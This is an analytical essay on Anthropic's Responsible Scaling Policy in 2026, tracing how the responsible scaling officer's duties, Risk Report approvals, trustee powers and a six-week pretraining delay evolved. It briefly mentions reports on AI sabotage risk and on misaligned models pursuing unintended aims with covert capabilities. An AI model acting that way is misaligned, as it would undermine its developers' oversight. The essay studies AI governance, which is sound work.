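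Anthropic announced another determination on February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic called the finding "our determination" and did not mention the RSO on the updates page.

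Anthropic handled this doubt differently from the doubt about Opus 4. In 2025 it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the higher standard. In 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but published a Sabotage Risk Report anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals. The report covered much of what that argument would have, so the practical difference may have been small. But when the evidence is subjective, the outcome depends more on who weighs it, and Anthropic did not explain what the RSO had concluded.

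There is even less public information about the officer's work on noncompliance. In version 2, Anthropic promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible breaches. The only cases on its policy updates page are the four shortfalls under version 1 that Anthropic identified in its own review, and the page describes no breach of version 2. This could mean that staff followed the new policy closely, that they rarely used the reporting channel, or that the RSO resolved cases that Anthropic did not publish.

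METR had asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the material behind it, including Anthropic's published document on Opus 4's testing. AIWI later noted that Anthropic had informally given METR information about how people used the reporting system, and hoped the company would start publishing such information regularly. AIWI suggested figures such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation.

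## 2026: version 3 and its revisions

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced the procedure Anthropic had used for Opus 4 and the version 2 promise behind it, which was to restrict any model that lacked its Required Safeguards, whatever rivals were doing. Under version 3, the company may go ahead if its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks, and it must publish their reasoning.

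### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone may make things worse. If a careful company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

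Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including a top-tier state that steals the weights or a malicious insider as senior as the CEO. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. It also plans to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

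Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind a careless rival, conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That looks premature if the promise was pressuring other companies. But a company that expects to break a promise under pressure is better off admitting that early than reinterpreting the wording later.

In the LessWrong discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter illustrated the argument against stopping alone with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Anthropic is the safer developer. Any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can reach the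 same conclusion, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

The argument also suits Anthropic commercially. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus as downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He summarized the core business plan as having AI improve AI, and said the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone independent to check when the collective-action argument applies, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

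### Six duties instead of seven

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the RSO six duties, down from seven in version 2.0. Version 3.0 already listed all six in the same words. Three are essentially unchanged from version 2.0: reviewing major contracts, overseeing implementation and resources, and handling reports of noncompliance. The table shows what changed in the officer's duties and powers.

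| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall responsibility | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| Proposing updates | To the Board | No recipient named in the list of duties |
| Approving decisions | Training or deployment, based on capability and safeguard assessments | Development or deployment, based on "our risk assessments" |
| Telling the Board of serious breaches | The RSO | The company ("we") |
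| Interpreting unclear passages | The RSO or the CEO | The RSO |
| Ordering an extra comprehensive assessment | The RSO alone | No equivalent |
| Limiting training just below a threshold | The RSO alone | No equivalent |

The new basis for approval makes the officer's job less definite. For Opus 4, the RSO had to decide whether particular safeguards met a written standard. A Risk Report instead has to explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", and reasonable people who agree on every test result can still disagree about that. That would make it harder to show that an RSO had approved a model wrongly.

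The RSO also lost the only two powers in version 2.0 that could slow things down without the CEO's agreement. Both were part of the old system of scheduled assessments and thresholds, so they may have disappeared only because that system did. But on paper, the RSO no longer shares the interpretation of the policy with the CEO, because Anthropic removed the footnote that let either of them make the final decision on ambiguous passages.

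The advantage of making the company responsible for telling the Board about breaches is that an RSO who made a mistake is no longer the one person whose job is to report it. The disadvantage is that no particular person has failed in their duty if nobody tells the Board.

### From Risk Report to Board

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

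Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of what they have to judge. Its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, has eight main claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The policy has no rule for what should happen if an RSO accepts seven of the claims but doubts the eighth.

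Once the CEO and the RSO have approved a report, they must "promptly" share it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the Board and the LTBT. Version 2.0 required them to give notice before a release, but didn't say how far in advance, so the directors have lost only a weak guarantee. Still, advance notice let directors ask the CEO to wait. Without it, they may have to ask for the withdrawal of a product that customers are already using.

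Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and it may release a model between two of them. Suppose the CEO and the RSO approve a report that comes out on March 1, and a much more capable model is ready on May 1. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of the new model's risks when it releases the model, but the steps for approving a Risk Report and notifying the Board don't clearly apply to that analysis. The RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions would still cover the release. But the RSP might not require anyone to tell the Board about that decision until the next report, which could be as late as September 1.

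The check can come even later for models that Anthropic uses only internally. If such a model is found to pose significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

### Checks on the two executives

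The most important new limit concerns marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Version 3.0 introduced this rule, the first in the RSP that lets the trustees refuse something. Until then they could only advise and receive information.

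The trustees' approval is probably more independent than the Board's. According to Anthropic's prospectus, CEO Dario Amodei sits on the Board and his sister Daniela chairs it. The RSP does not require the CEO to recuse himself when the directors vote on a report he has already approved.

The rule's weak point is the word "major". If the argument plays only a minor part, Anthropic must describe the competition and its own efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, but it doesn't need the extra approvals. The policy doesn't specify who decides which case applies. Under the sixth duty, the RSO would decide, and so would determine whether a decision needs approval from anyone besides the RSO and the CEO.

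Anthropic gave the trustees more power on April 29, in version 3.2. Under version 3.0, the company chose outside reviewers for its Risk Reports "in consultation with the Board and LTBT". The trust now has to approve the reviewers, and it can request a review of all or part of any report at any time. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly, including on model training and test results. These briefings may partly make up for the long intervals between reports.

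These reviews go further than the yearly procedural check, which continues. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and publish their view of its reasoning. Neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. But they receive the report up to a week after the Board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so a review doesn't delay the two executives, though it can embarrass them.

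A review is required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that readers need to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The RSO, the CEO, the Board or the trust can each declare that the public version leaves out too much. Making this declaration is one of the few things the RSO can do alone under version 3.

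Two other revisions slightly loosened scrutiny inside the company. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each report, but version 3.1, on April 2, replaced this with a general request for internal feedback. In July, Anthropic stopped giving the full report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees still get it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Version 3.3, on May 26, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for analyses between reports, but did not change the officer's role.

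Since version 3.0, staff have been able to report a breach either to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The recipients of any complaint about the officer must include a Board member. Anthropic must also update the directors every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, so the officer can no longer keep a case from them by finding that nothing was wrong. The earlier problem with the president remains. Daniela Amodei is both an executive and a director, so naming her as the alternative recipient would satisfy both requirements, and there is still no separate route for complaints about her brother.

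### Conditions for a delay

In Appendix A, Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

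Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The second also depends on evidence about the internal safety work of every relevant competitor, so missing evidence about just one of them could release Anthropic from it. In a third situation, where a rival has found a better and affordable safety measure, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

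Anthropic does not say in the appendix who decides whether one of these situations has arisen or who orders the delay. In version 3.1 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, again without saying who would be responsible for doing so.

These rules would change the earlier dispute over the 100-unit model, which the CEO wants to release and the RSO thinks may be dangerous. Under version 2.0, the model needed stronger safeguards if the RSO refused to accept the Capability Report. Under version 3.4, a refusal leaves the Risk Report without its second approval, but no rule then delays the release or requires any safeguard. The deadlock could still cause trouble for the CEO, because Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months and might miss the deadline. The RSO's best option might be to look closely at the CEO's reasons. If the CEO argues that rivals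 already sell equally dangerous models, the RSO can rule that marginal risk plays a major role, which would take the decision to the Board and the trustees. If the CEO argues only that the benefits are worth the risk, the RSO can't do this, and the policy provides no way to break the deadlock.

### The prospectus and the November decisions

It is uncertain who held the office by the end of 2026. Anthropic named Jared Kaplan to it in October 2024, but version 3.4 does not identify the officer or require the company to announce a change.

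The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 didn't make the officer's position any clearer. Kevin Frazier had found no explicit mandate to defer to the Board on releases. By contrast, Stokel-Walker reported that an agreement with California's attorney general gives a safety committee in OpenAI's non-profit explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. If he is right, the trustees' veto over marginal-risk decisions depends on the founders and employees allowing it.

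In November Anthropic announced that it had reached the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, this happens if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation. If better algorithms and more computation normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine).

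In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the outside group METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) pointed out that the statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" supports his reading.

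The sentence announcing the determination mentions neither the CEO nor the RSO. If the July rules still applied, reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, but the RSO would have to decide, under the sixth duty, whether the next Risk Report required an external review. Unless the trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. The determination did not settle whether the next report would cover such a model, because Anthropic had based it on models it did not have yet.

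On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model, but news reports differed on what the company was delaying. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also described a delayed release, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training.

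Ortutay's version matches Amodei's own words. In the paragraph StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks or more, from November until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay will probably push back the model's release, but in that paragraph Amodei does not mention holding back any model Anthropic has already trained.

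Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the company also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and replace some outside software with its own.

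Amodei wrote "We recently decided" without specifying who "we" included. The RSO may well have taken part, since the officer's duties include approving development decisions, but Amodei's paragraph gives no evidence of it. The delay also does not look like one that Appendix A required. Amodei presented the decision as voluntary, and he wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely. The delay better fits the sentence in version 3.1 about pausing in other cases.

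A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay is some evidence against that reading, although OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but argues that developers need to slow down.

One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. An employee might, but the noncompliance channel is for reporting breaches of the RSP, and it isn't clear that faking a delay the policy never required would count as a breach.
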